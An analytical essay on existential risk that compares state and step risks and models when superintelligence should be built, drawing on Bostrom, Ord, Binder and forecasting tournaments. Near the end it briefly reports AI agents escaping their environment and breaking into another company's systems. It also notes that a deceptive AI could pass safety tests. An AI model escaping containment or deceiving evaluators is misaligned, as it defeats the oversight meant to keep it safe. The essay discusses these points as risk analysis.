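A state risk accumulates for as long as humanity stays in a given condition, while a step risk, also called a transition risk, comes from moving from one condition to another. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, traces the distinction to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The philosopher Toby Ord later used it in *The Precipice* (2020).

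Asteroids are the standard example of a state risk. If nobody deflects them, the chance that one of a given size hits the Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance that one hits by 2029, because there is one more year in which it could happen. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is *h*, the chance of at least one in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

A hazard of 0.1% a year comes to about 9.5% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. So a small state risk becomes a large one if people remain exposed to it for long enough, and the only way to prevent this is to lower the yearly hazard.

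A step risk doesn't grow in this way. If building the first superintelligence carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, that chance is 10% in 2030 and 10% in 2130, unless something else has changed in between. For this reason the EA Forum entry sees no general presumption for or against postponing a step. (Whether extra time would make this particular step safer is a separate matter, and the case for delay depends on it.)

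Not every danger fits neatly into one class. The EA Forum entry links natural risks with states and human-made risks with steps, and infers that most existential risk comes from steps, since human-made risks are by far the larger group. That inference seems hasty, because some human-made risks are at least partly states. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) counts nuclear war as a state risk, which is surely right, as we have lived with nuclear weapons for eighty years and could still have a nuclear war tomorrow. The same paper counts synthetic biology as a step risk, but it is also a state risk, because once people learn to make a terrible pathogen, the danger lasts as long as anyone knows how.

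Superintelligence isn't purely a step risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* assumes that total risk would stop rising once superintelligence arrived, because it would either have caused a catastrophe or be able to prevent all others. That assumption fits a single dominant machine with good goals. If dozens of companies and governments each built superintelligences and kept replacing them, any new one might go wrong, and the danger would accumulate as it does with nuclear arsenals. There might also be more than one step. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's book, Bostrom considers a future in which whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a particular brain on a computer) comes first, followed by a second transition to AI. Economists who model existential risk also distinguish the two patterns, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner do in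 *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025). Calling superintelligence a "step risk" is best read as assuming that the first transition matters most.

### The argument from continued progress

In 2014 Bostrom wrote in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, that machines will one day have superhuman intelligence. The only exceptions Bostrom allowed were that another dangerous technology destroys us first, or that we fall victim to some other existential risk. The next sentence adds a condition, that scientific and technological progress continues. Put as premises, the argument runs:

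1. If technical progress continues, people will eventually build superintelligence.
2. Only an earlier existential catastrophe or a lasting halt to progress would prevent this.
3. Building superintelligence carries a serious risk of existential catastrophe.
4. So a civilisation that survives everything else and keeps progressing will have to run that risk.

An optimist could accept the conclusion, because it is about facing a risk, not succumbing to it. The second premise adds little to the first, because if progress leads to superintelligence, anything that prevents superintelligence has to stop progress, or at least the relevant part of it. The argument therefore depends mostly on the first premise and on how likely a lasting halt is.

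Other risks can also persist after a catastrophe. Surviving one nuclear war would not rule out a second, and people who live through a plague can still catch the next one. But humanity can reduce those risks by scrapping warheads or improving vaccines while it continues to develop other technologies. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so there is nothing to scrap, and a civilisation that continues to develop other technologies will probably get closer to building it.

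The first premise would be false if superintelligence were impossible. Human brains prove that matter can think as well as a human does, but not that anything can think much better. Bostrom argues that the ultimate limits of information processing in machines are far beyond those of any brain, and that there are several ways to build a superintelligence. Engineers could borrow the brain's principles, work from pure mathematics, rely on brute computing power, or scan a brain and emulate it, which would need very sophisticated equipment but no deep new theory. Superintelligence would be impossible only if all of these failed. Bostrom's example of AIXI, a known mathematical design that would be superintelligent with enough computing power, is weaker than it looks because the amount it needs is physically impossible. Still, an emulated brain could presumably run faster than the original and in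 many copies, and it is hard to see what law of nature would hold such a group to the human level. It is much easier to believe that superintelligence is very difficult to build, but that would only affect when it arrives.

Progress might also stall. In a draft study of recovery from collapse, Luisa Rodriguez writes that Northern Song China had blast furnaces, printing and water-powered textile machinery, and by one historian's account the beginnings of an industrial revolution, which later stalled. Some inventions arrive long after they become feasible. Florian Jehn, in *How long until recovery after collapse*, mentions the wheelbarrow, which Europeans could have invented much earlier than they adopted it.

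Neither example shows progress stopping for good. Other places kept advancing when China stalled, and Europe eventually adopted the wheelbarrow. Stagnation would prevent superintelligence only if it were worldwide and permanent. If it ended after a thousand years, it would only have postponed the step to superintelligence while state risks accumulated. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in its own right.

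Permanent abstention is a better objection, because people choose whether to build superintelligence. But a ban has to hold every year, since a single breach may be enough to defeat it. If a ban has a 0.5% chance of failing each year, the formula for state risk gives it a 92% chance of failing within 500 years. That assumes a constant yearly chance, but the chance might fall. Taboos can grow stronger over time, and people who had lived well without superintelligence for ten generations might not want it. If the yearly chance started at 0.5% and halved every twenty years, the chance that the ban ever failed would be about 18%.

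A government strong enough to enforce a permanent, worldwide ban on superintelligence might be the kind of world government that Bostrom lists among existential catastrophes. But a ban on one technology need not stop the rest, and it isn't obvious that a rich, free civilisation without superintelligence would have lost most of its potential. The argument from continued progress allows for such a civilisation, since a lasting halt to AI is one of its two exceptions. It supports the claim that we will have to face this risk unless we decide not to and keep to that decision, but not the stronger claim that we will have to face it whatever we do.

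### A worked example

Percentages by cause can give a misleading picture of what survivors face. Statisticians speak of competing risks when one event prevents another, as when someone who dies in a car crash can no longer die of cancer. Suppose the background hazard, the yearly probability of existential catastrophe from everything except superintelligence, is 0.2%, and that building superintelligence carries a 10% step risk. If it arrives in year *T*, the chance that it causes the catastrophe is

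(1 − 0.002)<sup>*T*</sup> × 10%,

where the first factor is the chance that humanity gets that far.

| Superintelligence arrives in | Another cause strikes first | Superintelligence causes the catastrophe | Total | Risk to those who reach the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | 2.0% | 9.8% | 11.8% | 10% |
| Year 50 | 9.5% | 9.0% | 18.6% | 10% |
| Year 100 | 18.1% | 8.2% | 26.3% | 10% |
| Year 500 | 63.2% | 3.7% | 66.9% | 10% |

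Viewed from year 0, moving the arrival of superintelligence from year 10 to year 100 reduces the risk it poses from 9.8% to 8.2%, but only because another existential catastrophe happens first in about 18% of cases. Superintelligence's share of total existential risk before and during the transition falls more sharply, from 83% to 31%. Superintelligence is no safer in year 100, and anyone alive then would still face the full 10% risk.

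The example assumes that the step risk doesn't change with time and that the two kinds of risk are independent. It also leaves out any risk after the transition. A background hazard of 0.2% is rather high, because Ord's estimates for causes other than AI add up to nearly 7% over a century, or about 0.07% a year.

*Superintelligence 27* reports Bostrom's view that the state risks of waiting in our pre-AI condition are low compared with the step risk from AI. It also reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei, who argues that AI is a poor explanation for why we see no alien civilizations. If the Great Filter is still ahead of us, Amodei says, we should therefore worry more about other dangers, including ones we haven't thought of, and especially those that come before AI. This depends on the filter being ahead of us, but it could just as well be the origin of life. Suppose, though, that Amodei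 is right and the background hazard is as high as 1% a year. If superintelligence arrived in year 100, another catastrophe would come first in 63% of cases, and superintelligence would cause the catastrophe in only 3.7%. People who survived until it arrived would still face a 10% risk from it.

### Estimates by cause

Real estimates are much less tidy. In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, Hadshar compares the figures in Ord's book with those from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future, and 80 experts in fields related to existential risk.

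Participants refined their forecasts over four stages, arguing in teams and writing out their reasons, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to award a prize, so for questions beyond 2030 the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts. A "catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of humans died within five years. "Extinction" included a fall in population below 5,000. The figures for pathogens come from a separate survey, because the funders worried about spreading dangerous information. The expert figure for engineered pathogens is from *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and the one for nuclear war is from the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

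| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Experts: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% | 2.13% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% | 4% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% | not given | 1% |
| Natural causes such as asteroids | 0.01% | 0.0043% | not given | 0.05% |
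| All causes | 16.67% | 1% | 6% | 9.05% |

AI ranks first in all three sets of estimates as a cause of extinction or existential catastrophe, but Ord's figure is 26 times the superforecasters'. Part of the gap arises because Ord's figures cover every kind of existential catastrophe, not just extinction, and a period twenty years longer. These differences could explain the whole gap only if non-extinction catastrophes, such as permanent tyranny, were much more likely than extinction.

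The last column is the most useful here. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI was about five times as likely to cause human extinction. Dividing one median by another is crude, but it suggests that they expected roughly one in fifty nuclear catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with one in six AI catastrophes. On these estimates, humanity would survive nearly all nuclear catastrophes, but the survivors would still face the risk from AI.

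The forecasts in the table also combine the chance that anyone builds advanced AI by 2100 with the danger if they do. Survivors who build it face only the danger, which a follow-up survey came closer to measuring. The superforecasters who answered it had earlier given a median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 of 0.225%. When they were told to assume AGI by 2070, their median for extinction rose to 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. For experts, the corresponding figures were 2%, 6% and 7%. The follow-up questions didn't name a cause of extinction, so the comparison isn't exact, but the increase is what one would expect of a step risk.

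It is unclear how much trust these forecasts deserve. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasion, hardly changed anyone's view and brought the specialists and superforecasters no materially closer. Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower risks, and the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put extinction from AI at 0.088%. Hadshar suggests that they did well on this measure simply because superforecasters are a small social group who already knew what the others thought. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

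The expert sample was also unusual. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 51% of experts dropped out, against 19% of superforecasters, and that 42% of experts had attended an effective altruism meetup. Another commenter cited a survey of the public in which asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction by six orders of magnitude. A member of the institute's staff thought the effect would be smaller for the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities. Even a much smaller effect would be larger than most of the differences in the table. Like others, I think the ranking is more useful than the numbers.

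The Forecasting Research Institute ran another survey between 19 May and 10 June 2026, this time of a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their forecasts of catastrophes that kill more than 10% of people, under two scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. With rapid progress, the median expert's figure for a catastrophe from any cause was 15%.

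The panel's experts attributed about 67% of the total risk to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. Some who gave AI a high share thought it was becoming so entangled with every other danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Those who gave it a low share thought war and disease remained large risks on their own. The two groups disagreed partly about how to classify deaths. If a government uses AI to plan a nuclear strike, one forecaster may attribute the deaths to AI and another to war. The panel's question concerned the death of a tenth of humanity, so most people would survive most of these catastrophes, whatever the cause.

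### Whether survivors would build it again

A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would cause over 800 million deaths, more than any event in history, but leave more than seven billion people alive. If it spared the main industrial countries, AI research might resume within a few years. It is harder to judge what would happen if civilisation collapsed.

Drawing on research by the existential-risk scholar Haydn Belfield, Rodriguez considers an extreme case in which the survivors' descendants lose both industry and farming. Our species took 200,000 to 300,000 years to reach a technological society the first time. Rodriguez expects leftover tools and knowledge to make recovery 3 to 90 times faster, and guesses it would take 100 to 3,700 years optimistically and 1,000 to 33,000 pessimistically. Combining these times with a natural extinction rate of one in 870,000 a year gives a 97% to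 99.99% chance of recovery.

That last figure is another state-risk calculation, and it is too reassuring. It gives the chance that no natural disaster kills the survivors while they rebuild, but it assumes that they would rebuild if nothing killed them, which is the main thing in doubt. Rodriguez wrote the draft in 2019 and 2020 and published it more than two years later, with a warning that parts were probably substantially wrong. By then Rodriguez thought lasting stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers.

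Jehn estimates that going from hunting and gathering to an industrial society would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500, if conditions are favourable. The first stage, reaching established farming, takes about 2,000 years, judging by archaeological evidence. Growing from there into a complex pre-industrial society takes about 2,500 years, the typical period in records from 23 regions. Industrialising takes another 500, judging by how the share of people working on the land fell. Jehn thinks survivors would probably get back to pre-industrial levels, but finds it "quite uncertain" whether they would get further.

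The main reason to doubt that industry would return after a collapse is that the industrial revolution happened only once. Farming began independently in several places, which suggests that it would begin again. Industry began in Britain and spread, and historians disagree about whether Rome or Song China could have industrialized first. Rodriguez points out that we should expect only one industrial revolution in a connected world, because other countries copy the first success before they can have their own. Its happening only once is therefore not a reason for pessimism, though there is still little reason for optimism.

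Jehn also worries that we have used up the coal and metals that were easy to reach. Rodriguez has a good reply about coal. A single surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice what all of Britain produced in 1850, and charcoal could replace some coal. A civilisation that collapsed several times might not have enough accessible coal left.

Knowledge matters more. The Romans built with concrete, but people mostly lost the ability to make it until 1824, even though the Pantheon was still standing. Modern survivors would have books as well as ruins. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries in the world, about 80,000 of them in countries with very dry regions that a nuclear war would probably spare. Books would teach crop rotation and germ theory well enough, but they are much worse at passing on skills that people learn by practice.

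Chip-making is full of such skills. A handful of factories, most of them in Taiwan, make the most advanced chips, and they depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. A war that destroyed those sites but left other industrial countries standing could set AI back by years, perhaps by a decade or two if it killed most of the engineers. Survivors might still run existing AI models on their remaining chips while those lasted. After a complete collapse the delay would be far longer, but rebuilding the chip industry would account for little of it. Getting from the transistor to large AI models took about 75 years, and nobody knew beforehand that it would work. If a society had taken thousands of years to regain electricity, another century would probably not prevent it from building AI, especially if it knew from surviving books that this was possible.

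These are guesses, and humanity might never reindustrialise. In an interview with Fitch, Ord describes a ruined world whose people remain foragers forever as one form of existential catastrophe. Those people would never face superintelligence, but they would not count as having survived for the purposes of this argument.

### Better or worse prepared

Survivors who rebuilt might approach AI more carefully than we have, because they would know from experience that civilisation can fail. If AI had contributed to the collapse, they might also fear it. They would inherit some of our research on AI safety, along with the research on how to build AI.

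Scarce chips might even make machine intelligence safer. *Superintelligence 27*, part of the notes on Bostrom's book, summarises the view that abundant hardware is probably bad for safety because it lets people build machine intelligence by brute force, with less understanding of how it works. A recovering society with few chips might have to understand more before it could build anything dangerous. But if theory got well ahead of hardware, new chip factories could cause a sudden jump in ability, leaving little time to react.

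There are at least as many reasons to expect survivors to be worse prepared. They would be poorer and more desperate, so they would find it harder to refuse a machine that seemed able to fix everything. Rodriguez suggests that if recovery took longer than a lifetime, people might lose some of modern society's values as well as its technology. War might leave rival states that trusted one another even less than today's do. In the conversation with Fitch, Ord calls conditions that make other dangers worse "risk factors", and guesses that ruling out war between great powers would remove about a tenth of all existential risk this century. Survivors would also face the dangers of nuclear weapons and engineered diseases a second time before they redeveloped AI.

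Societies may get better at recovering from disaster with practice, and modern civilisation has had little of it. Jehn describes a study by Riris and colleagues of human populations over 30,000 years, which found that groups that suffered more frequent declines tended to recover from them faster.

It is hard to say whether another catastrophe would make the survivors' transition to superintelligence safer or more dangerous than ours. A bad war that left institutions standing might make people more cautious without making them desperate, and one that destroyed institutions would probably do the reverse. In either case, survivors would still face the transition, but the 10% in the worked example shouldn't stay fixed.

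### Weaker AI may do the damage first

The other catastrophe could also come from AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (2023) argues that AI weaker than superintelligence is likely to cause the first crisis. Once a system is better than every human expert, companies could copy it into billions of artificial workers. In the Solow model, a standard model of economic growth, doubling both capital and labour doubles output, so the economy could grow enormously before anyone built a superintelligence. The article warns that growth on this scale could destabilise societies and perhaps bring down states, along with the institutions needed to manage later risks.

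The speed seems exaggerated. The article describes 5,000 years of economic history compressed into a couple of months, but it also says that capital would be the limit, and factories and power stations take years to build. The order of events is also uncertain. A company with expert-level AI might use it for AI research before selling it, and superintelligence could then arrive while the rest of the economy looked much as it does now.

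Many experts and forecasters share the broader worry. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. If progress is rapid, the experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democratic economies would slide into authoritarian rule by 2040. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes on current trends. "Catastrophic" there could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms, so most of these outcomes would fall far short of existential catastrophe. Ord told Fitch that mass unemployment caused by AI could also be a risk factor, if distressed countries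 turned to radical policies.

Early damage of this kind would make the worked example too simple, because the background hazard and the step risk would no longer be independent. Weaker AI could raise the background hazard by making wars and coups more likely, and the step risk by leaving nobody competent to oversee the transition. Some of the institute's forecasters instead expected early disasters to frighten governments into protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity, but that requires governments that still work. Where governments had collapsed, nobody could regulate superintelligence, although the collapse would also temporarily prevent anyone there from building it.

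## Weighing the danger of waiting against the danger of building

The worked example in the previous section assumed that the step risk from superintelligence was 10% no matter which year it was built. But researchers could use extra years to make superintelligence safer, while humanity would remain exposed to wars, plagues and other dangers that a safe superintelligence might prevent. The best time to build it depends on how fast the step risk falls and how fast the risk from these other dangers adds up.

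### The order of arrival

Suppose we will develop both superintelligence, which carries a 10% step risk, and a new biotechnology, which carries a 5% step risk. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can protect us from the biotechnology, so the total risk is 10%. If the biotechnology comes first, we face both risks, and the total is 14.5%. In 2002, Bostrom favoured developing superintelligence early for much the same reason. State risks such as nuclear war strengthen the case for developing it early, since a safe superintelligence could end those too.

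But if the delay let researchers halve the risk from superintelligence, developing the biotechnology first would give a total risk of 9.75%, slightly less than 10%. So which order someone prefers depends mostly on their guess about how quickly AI safety will improve. Nobody can choose the order freely, because better AI also speeds up biotechnology.

### A model of when to build

In a survey of earlier work, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, credits Binder (2021) with a minimal model of this trade-off. Let *r* be the background hazard and *x* the step risk if people build superintelligence at time *t*. Safety research makes *x* fall at a steady rate λ. Humanity reaches time *t* with probability e<sup>−*rt*</sup> and then survives the step with probability 1 − *x*. The model assumes that a successful superintelligence ends all other existential risk, so the overall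 chance of survival is

e<sup>−*rt*</sup>(1 − *x*).

Waiting a little longer has a benefit and a cost. The step risk falls by λ*x* a year. Meanwhile, something else may destroy a humanity that would have come through the step, which happens at a rate of *r*(1 − *x*) a year. Waiting is worthwhile while the benefit exceeds the cost, and the best moment to build comes when they are equal:

λ*x* = *r*(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = *r*/(*r* + λ).

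This threshold doesn't depend on how dangerous superintelligence is at the start. A higher starting risk only means a longer wait to reach the threshold. The table below assumes a starting risk of 20%, so building immediately would give an 80% chance of survival.

| Background hazard per year | Yearly fall in step risk | Build when the risk reaches | Wait | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
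| 0.1% | 10% | 1.0% | 30 years | 96% |
| 1% | 10% | 9.1% | 8 years | 84% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 4.8% | 72 years | 89% |
| 1% | 2% | 33% | none | 80% |

In the last row, safety improves so slowly and the world is so dangerous that waiting isn't worth it. In the first row, which is closer to Ord's estimates of the background hazard, waiting is worth a great deal. Building too early is also much worse than building too late. Building after 10 years instead of 30 would lower the chance of survival from 96% to 92%, while building after 50 would lower it only to 95%.

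The weakest part of the model is λ, the rate at which the risk from superintelligence falls. Nobody has measured it, and we have no good reason to expect the risk to fall by the same fraction every year. Research might solve the easy problems and then stall, leaving a risk that no amount of waiting would remove. The model also implies that humanity should build superintelligence eventually, however dangerous it is, because any constant background hazard eventually kills everyone and even a 1% chance of escape is better than none. That conclusion no longer holds if we can bring the background hazard close to zero by other means.

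People who use the same formula can still disagree about when to build, because they face different hazards. A government that saw a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed in a nuclear war would accept a 9% risk from superintelligence, even though the right threshold for humanity might be 1%. Gradual advances in safety would mostly lead that government to build sooner, since it would go ahead as soon as the risk fell to 9%.

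### Bostrom's sums for people now alive

Bostrom starts from the fact that an individual faces a much higher hazard than a government does, because everyone dies. He compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and notes that 170,000 people die every day. He takes a "person-affecting" perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves the "impersonal" perspective, which would also count everyone who might live later, for future work.

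His simplest calculation compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. If people have 40 years left on average without it and would have 1,400 years with it, then building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. The 40 is roughly world life expectancy at birth, about 73, minus the median age, a little over 30. The 1,400 assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of death at the 0.07% or so that healthy people in their early twenties now face. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the break-even risk would be 33%. Everyone also has to get the treatment. One commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points out that average life expectancy would barely move if only billionaires did.

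Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety improves. These are some of his optimal delays:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | at once | at once | at once | at once | at once |
| 1% | at once | at once | at once | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
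| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The published table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A commenter who rebuilt the model found the mistake, and the formula confirms the correction.) Delays are longest when safety improves slowly but steadily. If it improves very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves, waiting achieves little while people die.

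The results are sensitive to the model's other assumptions. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the table is to build at once. If people care 3% less about each later year, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, building at once is best again. Most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying today. Once Bostrom allows for that kind of caution, the best delay is 4.4 years, when the risk of killing everyone would still be 48%.

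Bostrom also notes that the best launch date differs between people. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice do, tends to favor an earlier launch.

### Why his delays are so short

In the table, a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year justifies a wait of only eight months. Binder's model gave 30 years for the same risk and the same rate of progress. The difference comes almost entirely from the hazard. An average of 40 years left to live means a yearly hazard of 1/40, or 2.5%, which is 25 times the 0.1% in Binder's first case. At 2.5%, Binder's threshold is 20%, the same as the starting risk, so there is almost no reason to wait.

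Ordinary deaths are terrible for those who die, but new generations replace them. If superintelligence killed everyone, there would be no future generations. A person-affecting calculation treats both kinds of death alike except for their timing, so it leaves out the loss that makes extinction an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's own earlier work.

The hazard in Bostrom's model also seems too high for judging short delays. The model has 2.5% of people die each year because it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today will die decades from now. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, which is under 0.8% of the world's population. With a hazard of 0.8%, the best wait for a 20% risk becomes about ten years instead of eight months, still counting only people who are alive now.

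Better medicine would lower the hazard further. Bostrom accepts that if we became confident that age-related decline would soon drop by 90%, it might make sense to put off superintelligence for 50 years, since most people could still expect to live to see it. Commenters complained that he never estimates how likely such medicine is without superintelligence, and that he ignores cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival. Bostrom replied that progress in either would justify a longer wait, but that longevity research has been slow and few people sign up for cryonics.

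### A short pause after AGI

The models so far assume that somebody could launch superintelligence today. Bostrom next divides the future into a period before AGI exists and a period when it exists but its makers hold it back. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI arrives, because researchers could then study the real system and use it in their work. In his scenarios, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, at 25% a year for the next year, at 5% or 10% a year for five more years, and then at 2% a year.

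When AGI is available immediately and progress in the five-year stage is 5%, the best pause is 3.6 months for a risk of 5%, 1.3 years for a risk of 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for a risk of 80% or more. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If people could also speed up the arrival of AGI, doing so would be better in many of his scenarios because the period of rapid safety progress would start sooner.

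These pauses end exactly when the assumed stages do, since 3.6 months is 0.3 years and the later stages end after 1.3 and 6.3 years. The advice to pause briefly therefore follows largely from the schedule Bostrom chose. If the burst of safety progress never came, or came only after several years, the best pause and the case for hurrying towards AGI would both be different.

So far there is little sign that the burst will come on time. Companies already use AI to do AI research, and Fortune (2026) reports that some people hope this will produce a breakthrough in alignment, while many safety experts doubt that alignment would keep up with other abilities. OpenAI has admitted that it does not yet know how to safely reach AI that improves itself without human help. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that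 no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. The previous month, some of OpenAI's agents had escaped their intended environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier model development.

Bostrom makes the pause more flexible by adding safety tests. An AI with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe fails a given test 30% of the time, and its makers launch or wait depending on the results. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. The improvement is small because the tests are weak, and a deceptive AI might appear safer on them than it is. Bostrom adds that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans based on the results.

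### The critics

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström, a mathematician who has written on existential risk for years, finds it striking that Bostrom now leaves out future generations, after his earlier work did so much to put them at the centre of the debate. He calls the stated restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because Bostrom can answer objections to the conclusions by saying that they follow from a perspective he was merely exploring. Readers of the abstract might well miss the restriction, since the comparison with surgery comes before any mention of it.

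Bostrom answered similar complaints in the comments below his paper. He wrote that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, but that it may be one component of a more plausible view, and that it helps to work out what each component implies. He also thinks governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. His critics replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist.

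That reply seems right, and a calculation by one of the commenters supports it. Suppose people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, a delay of eight months maximizes their life expectancy, at 1,120 years. If they accept 1,008 years instead, they can wait 11 years. By the same formula, the longer wait cuts the risk of extinction from about 19% to 6%. If they would give up half their life expectancy, the best delay is at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's table, except those where they would never launch. Someone who cares even a little about posterity should therefore reject the case for haste.

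Häggström also objects that the paper's calculations measure well-being and ignore most of what people want. He thinks the average person wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a life of a thousand years. In a related comment below the paper, Jan Kulveit wrote that people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours delay but concern for ageing parents favours speed, and that wanting the world not to end belongs in the impersonal analysis he had set aside. The second answer is unconvincing, because a person-affecting calculation ought to include the interests of people who already exist, and their wish for humanity to continue is one of those interests.

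Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. He thinks unanimity would be too much to ask, and he calls Bostrom's silence about consent elitist. Bostrom told Kulveit that working out the consequences of a choice doesn't settle who should make it, just as a doctor can explain the odds and leave the decision to the patient. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but the comparison is flawed because a patient who chooses surgery risks one life, while whoever launches a superintelligence risks everybody's.

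Another commenter asked whether we would kill 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. The simplest version of the model treats this as equal to a 97% chance that everyone dies. Almost anyone would find the certain killing monstrous, even though it leaves survivors who could have children. Bostrom answered that 97% is only the break-even point for life expectancy, which does not make such a risk acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may be morally different from letting technology progress, even if the outcomes are the same. Others worried about fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controlled the AI. The models leave these out, and including them would favour waiting.

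### If success does not make the future safe

Binder's model and much of the case for an early superintelligence assume that success would end existential risk. This is a version of the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the danger is unusually high now but will fall to a very low level and stay there if we get through the present period. Thorstad criticised the hypothesis in work from 2022 and 2023. If humanity ran a 20% risk of extinction in every century, it could expect to last about five centuries, and removing all of this century's risk would add only one more century. Surviving the present would secure an enormous future only if the danger then dropped sharply and stayed low for a very long time. Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting this are too weak.

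One such reason is economic. As Bostrom summarises it, Aschenbrenner (2020) argued that humanity can already make technologies that could destroy it but can't yet afford much protection against them, so faster growth could shorten the dangerous period. This works only if governments spend the extra wealth on safety, and keep doing so for as long as the technologies exist. A single well-meaning superintelligence might protect humanity more directly, by policing every dangerous technology at once. But if success leaves several powers each with an obedient superintelligence, they could still go to war, with better weapons than before.

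The assumption is easy to relax. Suppose that a successful superintelligence lowers the yearly hazard from *r*<sub>0</sub> to *r*<sub>1</sub> instead of to zero. Without it, humanity can expect to last 1/*r*<sub>0</sub> years. If we build it at once, we can expect (1 − *x*)/*r*<sub>1</sub> years. Building at once beats never building only if

*x* < 1 − *r*<sub>1</sub>/*r*<sub>0</sub>.

Bostrom's 97% is the same formula applied to a person, with 1/40 for the first hazard and 1/1,400 for the second. For humanity the answer depends on how much safer the world becomes. If superintelligence cuts the hazard by nine-tenths, it is worth a risk of up to 90%. If it cuts the hazard by a tenth, it is worth a risk of at most 10%, and if it leaves the hazard where it was, it isn't worth any risk at all. (This measures only how long humanity lasts, so it ignores any improvement in people's lives.)

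Those thresholds look generous because the only alternative they consider is never building. If people can wait for safety to improve, the best moment to build comes when

*x* = (*r*<sub>0</sub> − *r*<sub>1</sub>)/(*r*<sub>0</sub> + λ).

This is Binder's threshold when *r*<sub>1</sub> is zero, and with Bostrom's figures it gives his eight months. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year, superintelligence would halve it, and the step risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. Humanity can expect to last 1,000 years if it never builds and 1,600 if it builds at once. The threshold is now 0.5%, and the step risk takes 37 years to fall that far. Waiting until then raises humanity's expected survival to about 1,950 years. It therefore makes sense to wait longer when superintelligence would offer less protection.

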